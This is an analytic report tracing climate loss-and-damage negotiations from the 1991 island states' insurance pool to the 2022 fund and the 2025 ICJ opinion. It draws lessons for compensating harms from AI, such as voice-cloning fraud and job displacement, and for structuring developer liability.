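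The emissions half of the pool's formula counted only the previous year's emissions, although later accounts often describe the pool as charging for historical responsibility. A country that had burned coal for a century and then switched to nuclear power would have paid little on that half. Toussaint thinks the drafters were probably just copying the international oil-spill fund, which charged its members according to the oil they had received the year before.

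Payments could start no earlier than ten years after the convention took effect, so the earliest date turned out to be 2004. They would start then only if the global sea level was rising at an agreed rate. If it wasn't, the pool's administrators would check again every five years, and payments would start if either the rate or the total rise had reached an agreed level.

For a claim to qualify, global sea level also had to reach an agreed height and rate of rise, and the sea along the insured stretch of coast had to reach an agreed distance above its starting level. Claimants would have to wait a year after the global thresholds were met. AOSIS left all of these thresholds blank for negotiation. It expected that claims might not arise for several decades, during which the money would earn interest. At 5 per cent a year above inflation, each dollar paid in 2002 would be worth $4.30 after 30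 years.

The long wait and the choice of sea level were both responses to the scientific uncertainty of the time. Scientists could measure sea level, but nobody in 1991 could prove that warming had caused a particular hurricane. AOSIS suggested that a parallel scheme might later cover drought and desertification.

The drafters also had to decide where adaptation ended and loss began. They used three existing categories of response to rising seas from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The pool would cover retreat, which means abandoning land. The climate fund would pay for protection, which means building seawalls and dikes or planting dunes. Accommodation means staying and living with the water, for instance by raising houses on piles or switching from crops to fish farming. AOSIS suggested dividing accommodation by timing, so that the pool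 would help a family that raised its house because the water had already reached it, and the climate fund would help one that did so years in advance.

When a country lost land because it had not built a wall, the administrators would ask whether reasonable measures could have avoided the loss. They would also consider whether the country had been able to get the money for those measures, at home or abroad, so a government too poor to build the wall could still have a claim.

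Valuing the losses was the least developed part of the plan. Experts would value everything in the insured areas in advance, using local economic output for things with a market price and "formulae to be agreed" for the rest. A remote atoll would be worth almost nothing if valued by output alone. AOSIS pointed out that the inhabitants would lose their homeland, and that the country might lose its economic rights over the sea for 200 miles around it. AOSIS wanted the valuation to include what people would pay to keep the option of using a place, or to know that it still exists, but it proposed no method for calculating this.

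The pool stayed in the draft treaty until the last negotiating session in 1992. Toussaint cites Wilford's account that negotiators then cut it, along with other detailed annexes, because time was short and some governments did not want detailed mechanisms in the convention. But industrialised countries had opposed the pool from the start. Gabbatiss quotes the lead US negotiator, Robert Reinstein, summing up his position as "No on targets, no on money".

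Other developing countries gave the islands limited help. The G77 wanted the United States, then the largest emitter, to join the treaty. At a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in early 1992, India, China and Brazil led the group to soften its language on guilt and historical responsibility. The group also dropped a paragraph that would have obliged the North to pay compensation. Most G77 members also had little to gain from a scheme limited to sea-level rise. The UNFCCC retained only the word "insurance" from the pool proposal, in a list of actions that governments should consider.

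### From Bali to Glasgow

"Loss and damage" first appeared in an agreed climate text in 2007, at the COP in Bali, where governments promised to consider "means to address" it as part of their work on adaptation. A year later AOSIS proposed a new three-part mechanism to insure countries against extreme weather, help them manage risk, and compensate them for gradual harms such as lost land, dying reefs and salty groundwater. Rich countries would again pay according to their wealth and emissions. CSSN's *Loss and Damage Finance* (2022), a briefing by a network of climate social scientists, notes that AOSIS no longer described the payments as mandatory. In Cancún in 2010, the islands got a two-year work programme that did not mention compensation.

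The coalition grew during those two years. The least developed countries had cared mainly about adaptation until Saleemul Huq, a Bangladeshi climate researcher, gathered their negotiators in Dhaka in 2012 to discuss loss and damage. He later said the meeting showed them that loss and damage was "not just a small-island thing". At that year's COP in Doha, the whole G77 backed a permanent mechanism, and developing countries refused to accept any outcome without one. US negotiators tried to delete it, and opposed any finance beyond the $100 billion a year that rich countries had already promised for mitigation and adaptation. After 36 hours of talks, they agreed that governments would set up a mechanism the following year, provided it came under adaptation.

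Typhoon Haiyan struck just before and during the next COP, in Warsaw in November 2013, and killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. Yeb Saño, who led the Philippine delegation, announced a hunger strike in the main hall. Negotiators for the G77 later walked out, angry in part at Australian delegates who had come in T-shirts, and hundreds of campaigners followed the next day. Negotiators settled the final wording in an hour-long huddle around Sai Navoti of Fiji, who spoke for the G77, and Todd Stern of the United States. The result, quoted in *Coming full circle* (Roberts and Huq, 2015), let each side keep its own view of the subject. Loss and damage stayed under adaptation, but governments acknowledged that it "in some cases involves more than" what adaptation can reduce.

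The Warsaw International Mechanism has a committee with ten members from developed countries and ten from developing ones. The mechanism's tasks are to improve knowledge, coordinate the organisations involved and enhance "action and support", including finance. It has no fund, and Hossain and colleagues say it has largely overlooked finance. Lisa Vanhala, a political scientist at University College London, observed many of the committee's meetings. In an interview on the University of Copenhagen podcast *The Climate Show*, she says that developed countries tended to appoint specialists in disaster risk, and that experts in linking weather events to climate change gradually dropped out of the work.

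Before the Paris conference of 2015, the United States and its partners in the Umbrella Group wanted no mention of loss and damage in the new treaty, but small islands would not accept a treaty without it. The leaders of Jamaica, St Lucia, Tuvalu and the United States worked out a compromise in private, and CSSN reports that other governments saw it only in the closing hours, when they had to accept or reject it as it stood. Loss and damage got its own article, Article 8, separate from adaptation. In return, governments ruled out using the article as a basis for liability or compensation. Article 9, which obliges developed countries to provide finance for mitigation and adaptation, does not mention loss and damage.

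Over the next six years, developing countries repeatedly asked for money, but their requests mostly led to meetings. Officials from developed countries hardly spoke at a 2018 "expert dialogue" on the subject. In Madrid in 2019, the G77 asked for "new and additional" finance, but governments agreed only to create the Santiago Network, which is supposed to connect vulnerable countries with organisations that can give technical help.

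In Glasgow in 2021, the G77 and China proposed a finance facility on behalf of 134 developing countries. The United States, the European Union and Australia led the opposition, arguing that governments first needed to understand how such funding would work. The conference settled on another series of talks, the Glasgow Dialogue. Scotland, which is not a party to the climate treaties, pledged £2 million, the first money any government had earmarked for loss and damage.

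### The bargain at Sharm el-Sheikh

Developing countries spent much of 2022 trying to get loss-and-damage finance onto the agenda of COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. A subject that isn't on the agenda usually gets no formal negotiation of its own. The G77 requested an agenda item at the June talks in Bonn. Governments were still arguing about it just before the conference opened, in what Carbon Brief's *COP27* calls a "mammoth" fight of more than 48 hours.

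In 2022, developed countries finally agreed to discuss "funding arrangements" for loss and damage. Sameh Shoukry, the Egyptian foreign minister and conference president, read out the terms. The discussions would exclude liability and compensation and aim for a conclusive decision no later than 2024. Several developed countries later tried to write the exclusion of liability into the decision itself, but failed.

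Pakistan chaired the G77 that year. Monsoon floods had killed more than 1,700 people there since June and affected about 33 million, and official estimates put the damage and economic losses at around $30 billion. Pakistan emits less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. Its climate minister, Sherry Rehman, became a central figure in the talks.

The G77 wanted governments to create a fund immediately and settle the details later. Developed countries preferred what they called a "mosaic" of funding sources, including development banks, humanitarian aid and insurance. During the conference, the G7 group of rich democracies and a group of vulnerable countries launched one such scheme, the Global Shield, outside the UNFCCC. Critics of insurance objected that poor countries would still have to pay premiums, an arrangement that Avinash Persaud, the climate finance envoy of Barbados,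 described as "victim pays, just in instalments".

The European Union changed its position on Thursday 17 November, the day before the conference was due to end. Energy Monitor reported that the announcement surprised delegates. Frans Timmermans, the EU's climate chief, offered to support a fund if it served the most vulnerable countries and drew on a broad range of donors. This would mean asking for money from large emitters such as China, which the UNFCCC still treats as a developing country. He also wanted stronger commitments to cut emissions. The offer gave small islands what they wanted, but it asked China to contribute and left it unclear whether a middle-income country like Pakistan would qualify. This could have divided the G77, but the group stayed together.

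This left the United States as the most important opponent. Its officials had argued in June that existing climate finance and humanitarian aid were the right channels, and they had long worried about enabling compensation claims. On Saturday, with the conference already running late, they accepted a fund that carried no liability. By then the United States would have had to block it without the EU, which may have mattered more than any change of mind about the fund.

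Governments adopted the decision early on Sunday 20 November. IISD's *COP 27 Establishes Funding Arrangements for Loss and Damage* says the conference ended more than 39 hours late. Rehman told the BBC (2022) that the deal "restores the credibility of the COP process".

The UNFCCC decision combines the two sides' demands. Governments established "new funding arrangements" for developing countries that are particularly vulnerable to climate change, using sources inside and outside the climate treaties. They established a fund as part of these arrangements. They acknowledged in the preamble that existing arrangements "fall short", contradicting the US argument of a few months earlier.

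The fund's mandate "includes a focus on addressing loss and damage", wording that settled a dispute. Developed countries usually spoke of "averting, minimising and addressing" loss and damage. CSSN explains that the G77 took averting to mean mitigation and minimising to mean adaptation. Money for all three could have gone mainly to the first two, so the G77 insisted on "addressing", which refers to harm that has already happened or that nobody will prevent.

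Governments referred most other questions to a Transitional Committee of 24 members, 14 of them from developing countries, which had a year to recommend how the fund should work. They had not decided how much money the fund would receive, who had to pay or how a country would qualify. The committee was to consider "expanding" the sources of funding, which left open the EU's demand for more donors. The EU got much less of what it wanted on emissions, as the final texts contained neither a 2025 deadline for global emissions to peak nor a commitment to phase down all fossil fuels.

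The new fund could cover many more kinds of harm, and many more countries, than the pool AOSIS had proposed in 1991. But it had no contribution formula, and nobody was obliged to pay into it.

### Why developing countries won

The G77 had asked for a similar fund in Glasgow and did not get one, so any explanation of the 2022 fund has to cover what changed in the following year as well as the previous three decades.

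The G77's unity was nearly essential. In Durban in 2011, its members could not agree on what they wanted, and the final text referred only to a possible mechanism. Once they united in Doha and Warsaw, they got the mechanism. Saño called agreement within the G77 "the most difficult battleground". Hossain and colleagues date the first united position to Madrid in 2019, but CSSN and Gabbatiss describe the group as united by 2012. On either account, the group was united in Madrid and Glasgow, but it won only a technical network and a series of talks. Because the COP decides by consensus, a large bloc can hold up an agreement until it gets a concession, but it cannot force anyone to pay.

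Disasters made refusal harder, but they happen every year and had not been enough before. One of CSSN's sources called Saño's protest in Warsaw a "public-relations nightmare" for wealthy countries, and in 2022 the country chairing the G77 had just suffered a catastrophic flood. But in 2017, Cuba's negotiator led the G77's push on loss and damage shortly after Hurricane Irma had hit his country, and the group did not even get a permanent agenda item. The 2019 cyclones in Mozambique did not lead to a fund in Madrid either. Vanhala raises the possibility that disasters in rich countries also affected their governments' thinking, but treats it as an open question.

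Roberts and Huq emphasise the role of science. The IPCC's 2007 report warned of thresholds beyond which some systems could not adapt without changing radically, and governments adopted the Bali text later that year, which Roberts and Huq don't consider a coincidence. Another major report appeared shortly before Warsaw. The timing is suggestive, but there is a COP every year, so some decision is bound to follow each report. Opponents also found new arguments as the science improved. Vanhala says that developed countries first questioned whether climate change was causing the damage. When researchers became better at linking particular events to warming, these countries put more blame on national governments for managing the risks badly.

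Vanhala also points to vague language to explain why the United States and others accepted the Warsaw mechanism after opposing the idea for years. Vanhala and Hestbaek (2016) studied this question in *Framing Climate Change Loss and Damage in UNFCCC Negotiations* by examining newsletters that circulated at the talks between 2003 and 2013. According to Vanhala's summary in *Strategic Ambiguity* (2016), the newsletters mostly discussed either compensation and liability or insurance and risk before 2009, after which a broader, vaguer notion of "loss and damage" became common, partly because of the Bali text. Each side could keep its own understanding of the problem while agreeing to the same words.

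In *Governing the End*, Vanhala (2025) studies the later committees on loss and damage, using more than 150 interviews and eight years of fieldwork. She concludes that the term was intentionally left undefined and that this serves some governments' interests. The 2022 decision fits her account, since governments that disagreed about a fund could all support "funding arrangements" that included one. Ambiguity helps explain how opponents could accept a fund, but it explains much less about why they did so in 2022, since negotiators could have used equally vague words in Glasgow a year earlier.

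It also had drawbacks for developing countries. In *The Climate Show*, Vanhala describes the institutions they won as "thinner" than they had expected, with little money and dependent on voluntary help from other UN organisations. Resilience's *Loss, Damage, and Justice in Global Climate Policy* (2025), based on another interview with her, presents the vague language as a way to put off questions of responsibility. In the same article, the researcher Anna Kirstine Schirrer suggests that a legally binding fund would probably never have been created.

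*Loss and damage* (2016), a study of governments' positions in the negotiations, gives more weight to the demand for compensation, arguing that this demand gave developing countries much of their influence up to Paris. This is compatible with Vanhala and Hestbaek's explanation, because a government that fears a claim for compensation has a reason to accept a vaguely worded mechanism instead.

Several things had changed by the end of 2022. The G77 had proposed its facility in the second week in Glasgow, without an agenda item, while in Sharm el-Sheikh the subject was on the agenda from the first day. Rich countries had missed their 2020 deadline for providing $100 billion a year, which made it harder for them to ask for patience. Pakistan could speak for the G77 and from its own experience. The developing countries' request had also become easier to accept, because they would settle for a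 fund without compulsory payments or an admission of fault. None of these changes looks sufficient by itself.

On the whole, the history suggests that developing countries gained more from staying united in a forum that needed their consent than from the ability to measure each country's emissions. The 1991 proposal, which would have based part of each country's bill on its emissions, failed. In 2022, governments agreed to a fund that did not tie contributions to emissions. The emissions record still mattered, because it supported the moral claim that helped keep such different countries together. But if the climate case is a guide, countries seeking redress for harm from AI could make progress without an exact account of who caused what, provided the states and companies producing the AI needed their agreement on something else.

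## Liability, compensation and proof of cause

### Three grounds for paying

A government that sends money to a flooded island may be paying a debt, covering its share of a common cost, or helping a neighbour. A debt rests on fault or on causal contribution, which means that the country's emissions helped raise sea levels. Fault requires that somebody broke a rule or was careless, so a country can contribute without fault, as many did by burning coal before anyone understood the effect. Sharing a common cost rests on ability to pay, so rich countries give more, whatever caused the sea to rise. Helping a neighbour rests on solidarity, the idea that countries depend on one another and owe each other help in a disaster.

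What a country owes depends on whether the ground for payment is contribution, ability to pay or solidarity. Ukraine, with its Soviet-era steelworks and power stations, would owe a good deal for past emissions but little on ability to pay. For Switzerland it would be the other way round. Contribution determines, at least in principle, both the total owed, which is the damage done, and each country's share. Ability to pay determines only the shares, and solidarity determines neither, but solidarity makes it easy to justify helping farmers whose drought had nothing to do with warming.

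Governments and lawyers often combine the grounds. The 1991 insurance pool, for example, combined contribution with ability to pay. In *Climate justice*, a report he wrote as the UN's special rapporteur on the right to development, Deva (2024) endorses "polluter pays" and solidarity as separate principles. He also argues that solidarity is in rich countries' own interest, because climate disasters elsewhere will cause conflict and forced migration that affect them too.

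### How responsibility dropped out of the texts

At the first session of the climate talks in 1991, Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, named "liability and compensation" among the pivotal issues, and several delegations invoked the polluter-pays principle. Toussaint traces how this wording then disappeared. The G77 gave up its paragraph on compensation in early 1992. Negotiators borrowed principles from the draft Rio Declaration, a broader environmental text of the same year, but left out its reference to countries' "different contributions to global environmental degradation". The convention still called for developed countries to take the lead, but no longer cited their large share of emissions as the reason.

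AOSIS also wanted a sentence preserving existing rights under international law, including those under the rules on liability for damage. It did not get one, and several small island states reserved those rights in their own declarations when they signed.

Toussaint concludes that a matter of moral responsibility became one of capacity and goodwill. This slightly overstates the change in the 1992 text. The negotiators kept a reference to developed countries' larger emissions in the preamble and kept those countries' duty to lead, but cut the wording that made the emissions the reason for the duty.

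In Paris in 2015, the United States wanted to exclude liability and compensation from the climate regime altogether. *Between negotiations and litigation* (2019), an article on Vanuatu's part in the talks, describes a late draft from the French presidency that would have put an exclusion into the treaty itself, where only a formal amendment could have removed it. In the final hours, Vanuatu's head of delegation called an emergency meeting with the presidency and said his country could not join a consensus on that text. The presidency dropped the clause, and a narrower one went into the decision accompanying the treaty. Paragraph 51 of that decision says Article 8, on loss and damage, "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

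Paragraph 51 covers only one article, and a later conference could change it by another decision. Calliari, Vanhala and colleagues (2020) point out in their legal commentary, *Article 8*, that the paragraph left other legal routes open. When they joined the agreement, Bolivia, the Philippines and several Pacific island states declared that they were not giving up any rights under the law of state responsibility.

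The conference president repeated the exclusion of liability and compensation when he opened the 2022 talks on a fund, and said the talks would rest on "cooperation and facilitation". Toussaint says that such a statement has no legal weight of its own but may affect how people later interpret the outcome. According to Deva, governments repeated the language in the 2023 decision that put the fund into operation. "Cooperation" is closer to solidarity than to ability to pay, since nobody has set a scale of contributions based on income.

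### Reparations or recovery

The main argument for giving up liability is that countries would not otherwise have reached an agreement. John Kerry, the US secretary of state in 2015, said that any reference to liability would have prevented the Paris deal. A fund whose payments do not count as compensation can also pay before anyone has worked out whose emissions caused a flood, and it can take money from governments that would never accept blame.

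Persaud, the Barbadian envoy, has defended the fund by arguing that it finances a resilient recovery. He called it an "unhelpful conflation" to describe the money as reparations, which "imply payment for past deeds".

The legal scholar Maxine Burkett argued in 2009 that climate reparations need three things: an apology, an award of money or something else that gives the apology weight, and a guarantee that the offender will not repeat the act. The loss-and-damage fund offers at most part of the second. For greenhouse gases, the guarantee would mean cutting emissions, so a country that paid reparations in Burkett's sense would also be committing itself to mitigation. Giving to the fund carries no such commitment, and a donor can still license new oil fields.

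Toussaint, like Burkett, worries that without an admission of wrongdoing, a fund "remains exactly that – a fund", and governments can treat their contributions as charity or disaster relief. In his view, each new committee on loss and damage took the talks further from compensation.

A finding of fault does not guarantee compensation either. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated the rights of Torres Strait Islanders by doing too little about climate change, and called for compensation for the harm they had already suffered. Toussaint reports that the Australian government interpreted the call for compensation as a recommendation about adaptation, pointed to its work with the islanders, and did not otherwise address it.

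Persaud's side has the stronger argument about what was achievable, since the United States had for thirty years refused every version that included liability. The critics are right that, as a result, no government is obliged to pay into the fund. But developing countries gave up only the option of basing a claim on Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, and they could still base one on general international law.

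### The International Court of Justice

Vanuatu led the campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly in 2023 to ask the International Court of Justice what the law requires of states on climate change and what the legal consequences are if they break it. The court issued its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The opinion is not binding, but it sets out the court's understanding of existing, binding law.

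The court found unanimously that states have duties under both the climate treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The central customary duty is to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. Due diligence roughly means the care that can reasonably be expected of a government given its means. Leaving the UNFCCC would not by itself release the United States from its duties under customary law.

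A state breaks the law when it fails to take appropriate action on greenhouse gas emissions, not simply by emitting. The United Nations opinion gives fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies as examples of where a state might fail. A government can also be responsible for not regulating private companies, even though the companies' emissions are not legally its own acts.

Some governments had argued that Article 8 replaced the ordinary rules on state responsibility. The court disagreed. The judges reasoned that Article 8 deals only with cooperation and does not address who is liable, so it cannot be a special rule on liability that displaces the general one. They treated paragraph 51, which was meant to keep compensation out of the Paris Agreement, as evidence that the agreement had left the matter to other law.

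A state that breaches its duties must stop the breach and make full reparation for the damage it causes. Reparation can mean rebuilding infrastructure or restoring an ecosystem, paying money, or giving "satisfaction", such as a formal apology. To obtain reparation, an injured state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its injury. The court accepted neither some governments' argument that such proof was impossible for climate change nor others' request that it presume the causal link. Where the extent of the damage is uncertain, judges may exceptionally award a lump sum on equitable grounds.

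An injured state may bring a claim against one wrongdoer without suing the others, but the International Court of Justice did not say how to divide compensation among the wrongdoers. *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ's Climate Advisory Opinion* (Tonmoy Halder, 2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, calls this the hardest part of the problem.

The opinion also treats solidarity as a source of legal duty. The judges based the duty to cooperate over rising seas on the interdependence of states and the need for "solidarity among peoples", and said this cooperation was not optional. Their reasoning weakens the assumption, common to both sides of the reparations debate, that a payment made out of solidarity must be voluntary, though it does not establish how much anyone should pay.

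On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly welcomed the ICJ's opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the opponents, and reports that the US delegate objected to treating the court's conclusions as binding obligations. The Secretary-General will report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance, and the Assembly will return to the subject in 2028.

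Vanuatu's first draft had also proposed an International Register of Damage to collect evidence of losses attributable to climate change. Diplomats told AFP (via TerraDaily) that the sponsors removed the register after objections from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and several oil producers. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* reports that the Trump administration had urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the whole resolution. Canada supported the resolution, but its representative called the text an "incomplete and at times inaccurate account" of the opinion, according to E&E News' *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition*. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) criticizes the follow-up process for ruling out any assessment of compliance or finding of responsibility.

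Vanuatu has kept citing the ICJ's advisory opinion in the climate talks, and PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026) reports that it has demanded that COP31 follow the opinion. The opinion may have more effect in national courts. UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN information page, reports nearly 3,000 climate lawsuits in some 60 countries.

### Proving what warming did

Anyone claiming compensation for climate damage must show that warming contributed to the event and how much of the damage a particular state or company caused. The court thought that science could often establish the first, and that the second had to be decided case by case.

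Scientists establish the first by using weather records and climate models to compare how often an event of a given severity happens in today's climate with how often it would happen without human emissions. Suppose a heatwave of a given severity has a 1 in 50 chance each year now and would have had a 1 in 200 chance without warming. Warming has then made it four times as likely, and the "fraction of attributable risk" is 1 − (1/200 ÷ 1/50), or 75 per cent. Over a long period, three out of four heatwaves at least that severe would not have happened without warming. The figure is not the share of deaths that warming caused in any one heatwave, because deaths also depend on things like housing and hospitals.

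Researchers can also estimate how much worse warming made an event. After Pakistan's floods in 2022, World Weather Attribution estimated from rainfall records that the heaviest five days of rain in the two worst-hit provinces were about 75 per cent more intense than they would have been in a cooler climate. Estimates from its models varied widely, and the highest were nearer 50 per cent. Rain is harder to simulate than heat, especially where it varies greatly from year to year, as it does in these provinces.

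To link damage to a named emitter, researchers rerun the comparison, leaving out only that emitter's greenhouse gases. They then use statistics on how heat affects economic output to convert the difference in temperature into money. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin did this for large fossil fuel companies in *Nature* in 2025. They estimated that emissions linked to Chevron had caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. Yann Quilcaille and colleagues studied 213 heatwaves in *Nature* later that year and found that about a quarter would have been virtually impossible without climate change. They attributed roughly half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since pre-industrial times to 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement.

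These results depend on a choice about whom to hold responsible for emissions, which science cannot settle. Both studies attribute the carbon dioxide from burning oil to the company that produced it, although a driver burned it and a government may have licensed the well. Deva cites a database that uses the same kind of accounting to assign over 70 per cent of historical carbon dioxide to 78 corporate and state producers. A court could find reasons to assign the same emissions either to the producers or to the countries where people burned the fuel, but it must avoid charging for the same tonne twice.

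The opinion complicates this further, because a state is liable for its breach, not for all its emissions. If a country produced 10 per cent of the relevant emissions but would have produced 6 per cent had it regulated with due diligence, then on one reading it owes compensation only for the remaining 4 percentage points. Estimating that share requires working out what the country would have emitted if it had obeyed the law, which is more speculative than running a climate model without Chevron's emissions.

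Better attribution could also harm the people it is supposed to help. Toussaint cites a warning by Guy Jackson and colleagues that attribution evidence could become a "prerequisite for finance or compensation". The countries with the most to claim often have the fewest weather records. In May 2023, floods around Lake Kivu killed hundreds of people in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. World Weather Attribution lacked the data to determine whether warming had played a part, so a fund that required attribution evidence would have had to turn the survivors away.

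Governments can introduce a requirement to prove cause through their choice of wording, without much debate. Calliari and colleagues note that the 1991 pool did not clearly require proof that warming had caused the sea to rise, while a working definition from 2012 covers only impacts "associated with" climate change. Nobody has settled whether that phrase requires correlation, causation or a full attribution study. The danger is greatest for a fund based on solidarity. Countries that rely on such a fund give up the legal force of a compensation claim, so they should at least not have to meet its burden of proof.

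### A stolen deposit and a lost contract

Some AI harms are easier to trace than any climate damage, while others are much harder. For example, a criminal might clone the voice of a company director in Nairobi and persuade an accountant to transfer $200,000. Police then seize the criminal's laptop and find an account with a commercial voice service, whose logs show the recording, the time and the text. In this case, both the exact loss and the person who committed the fraud are known.

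It is less clear whether the voice service caused the fraud. The climate method would compare what happened with what would have happened without that company's product, and the criminal might simply have used a competitor's. Leaving out one emitter always changes the result, because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to warming, but leaving out one of ten similar AI systems may change nothing, even though leaving out all ten would have prevented the fraud. Courts have ways to deal with harms that have more than one sufficient cause, but they would have to decide how far to extend them. They would also consider whether the company had ignored an obvious warning, such as a customer cloning voices without consent.

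Cause is even harder to prove for lost outsourcing work. Suppose a call centre in Manila loses its largest client, an American insurer that now answers most calls with an AI agent. The insurer might have cut the contract anyway because of a recession, a weaker dollar or a cheaper bid from Colombia. Economists could estimate how many jobs the AI industry as a whole had displaced in the Philippines by comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI, but they could not identify which workers in Manila would otherwise still have their jobs, or which developer was responsible.

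Some legal systems have dealt with the second difficulty by dividing liability according to market share. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy sue its manufacturers without proving which one had made the pills. A court or treaty could divide the cost of AI job losses in the same way. But DES was a defective product, and the call centre workers would have no defect to cite. Their client found a cheaper supplier, which the law ordinarily permits, so they would have no claim based on fault even if they could prove exactly who caused their job losses.

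Ability to pay and solidarity are better grounds than fault for helping people displaced by AI. The companies and countries that profit from AI can afford to support those who lose by it, and taxing those profits would not require proof of who displaced whom. Fault is the better ground for the defrauded company in Nairobi, because there is a wrongdoer and a specific sum to recover. An AI agreement that applied a single ground to every claim would serve one of these two groups badly. The removal of the climate damage register also suggests that governments would resist any shared record that could be used to assign blame, and existing records of AI incidents are incomplete.

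### Developers, deployers and home states

At least three parties could owe compensation for harm from an AI system: the developer, which trains the model; the deployer, a business or agency that uses the model and may be in a different country; and the home state, whose laws govern the developer.

The deployer is usually the easiest party to sue, because it dealt with the victim and chose where to use the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's website chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But a small deployer may not be able to pay for a large harm, and it cannot inspect or retrain a model it rents.

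The developer can do both, and usually has more money. A new EU directive on defective products expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but it would not help the workers in Manila. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If someone removes the safeguards from a freely available model, the original developer can argue that the modification caused the harm.

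A claim against the home state would follow the court's reasoning on private emitters and allege that the government failed to regulate with due diligence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. They derive it from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact scope and that experts disagree on whether AI poses an extinction risk.

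Their argument barely covers fraud or unemployment, because the duty in the climate opinion concerns harm to the environment, and no international court has extended it to economic harm from software. A claimant would also struggle to find a court. Neither the United States nor China, where most leading developers are based, accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another country could usually sue them there only with their consent.

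### What tankers and reactors offer

The nuclear and oil-spill conventions that the 1991 pool drew on had already dealt with some of these problems. Both systems impose strict liability, so victims do not have to prove fault. They hold one party liable, the operator of the nuclear plant or the owner of the ship, and require it to carry insurance. In return, they normally cap its liability.

Further layers of compensation cover losses above the ceiling. Under the nuclear conventions used by much of western Europe, the operator must cover at least €700 million. The state where the plant stands then covers losses above the operator's share up to €1.2 billion, and all the member states together cover the rest up to €1.5 billion. For tankers, the second layer is an international fund that collects from companies receiving more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. It also pays when the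 shipowner is bankrupt, or when nobody can identify the ship, provided the claimant shows that the oil came from a tanker.

The 1991 pool adopted only the shared layer. Toussaint explains that it spread losses among industrialised countries without making any of them liable, because its drafters thought ordinary legal tests of causation would not work for climate change. The full design suits AI better than it suits climate change, at least for accidents and crimes. A victim of voice-cloning fraud could claim first from the insured developer or deployer. If the police could not identify the system used, a fund paid for by large buyers of computing power could still compensate the victim, as the tanker fund does for oil spilled by an unknown ship.

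Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, proposed in 2024 that developers of frontier AI should bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophic accidents, with compulsory insurance. Under exclusive liability, victims would not have to sue a chain of companies that blame each other. But it would remove one reason for deployers to be careful. It also requires a party comparable to the operator of a nuclear plant, which is hard to identify when a model has been published and thousands of people can run copies of it.

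The conventions also depend on a narrow definition of damage. They cover losses such as injury, ruined property, clean-up costs and the income of fishermen who cannot fish, but they have never covered miners who lost their jobs because nuclear power replaced coal. An AI convention on this pattern would probably compensate fraud victims but not call centre workers whose jobs are automated, so the countries most worried about lost work would have little reason to support it.

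### When nobody can pay

Liability is meant to make companies careful and compensate victims, but it does neither well when the harm exceeds what the defendant owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than $500 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million a year. If liability were its only concern, it would spend at most that much each year to remove a risk whose expected harm is forty times as large.

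Compulsory insurance closes only part of the gap. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, held about three-quarters of a trillion dollars of capital in 2025, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. If losses exceed that level, either governments pay the rest or some victims are not fully compensated. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident came to more than ¥10 trillion, far beyond what the plant's owner could raise. Japanese law set no ceiling on the company's liability, but the government still had to provide the money and take control of the company.

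In a 2024 paper, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases when the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe, so that developers take the risk of catastrophe into account before one happens. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital, causing $10 million in damage, and a jury found that releasing the model had carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, the developer would pay an extra $200 million. But juries would have to estimate a risk about which experts differ enormously, and a catastrophe might happen without any smaller case before it.

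If an AI catastrophe killed millions of people but left governments standing, the survivors would need help recovering, and it would have to come mainly from states, on grounds of ability to pay or solidarity. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a claim, judge it or receive the money. Liability would then affect the developer's behaviour only because the developer might have to pay for smaller harms it caused first.

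The International Court of Justice noted that, under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks an international duty must stop even if it has caused no harm. If Druzin and colleagues are right that states have a duty to guard against extinction from AI, other states could demand regulation now, as the equivalent of mitigation, without waiting for harm to occur.

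## What the loss-and-damage fund has paid

The loss-and-damage fund had paid nothing to any country by 27 October 2026, almost four years after governments agreed to create it, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026). It had a board, a small staff, several hundred million dollars and 176 requests for help. The board plans to approve its first projects between 15 and 18 December 2026.

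### How the fund works

Governments adopted the fund's rules on the first day of the 2023 COP in Dubai. Climate Funds Update (2026), a research project that tracks climate finance, describes a board of 26 members, 14 of them from developing countries. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs four-fifths of the votes, so the developing countries cannot overrule the donors with their majority alone.

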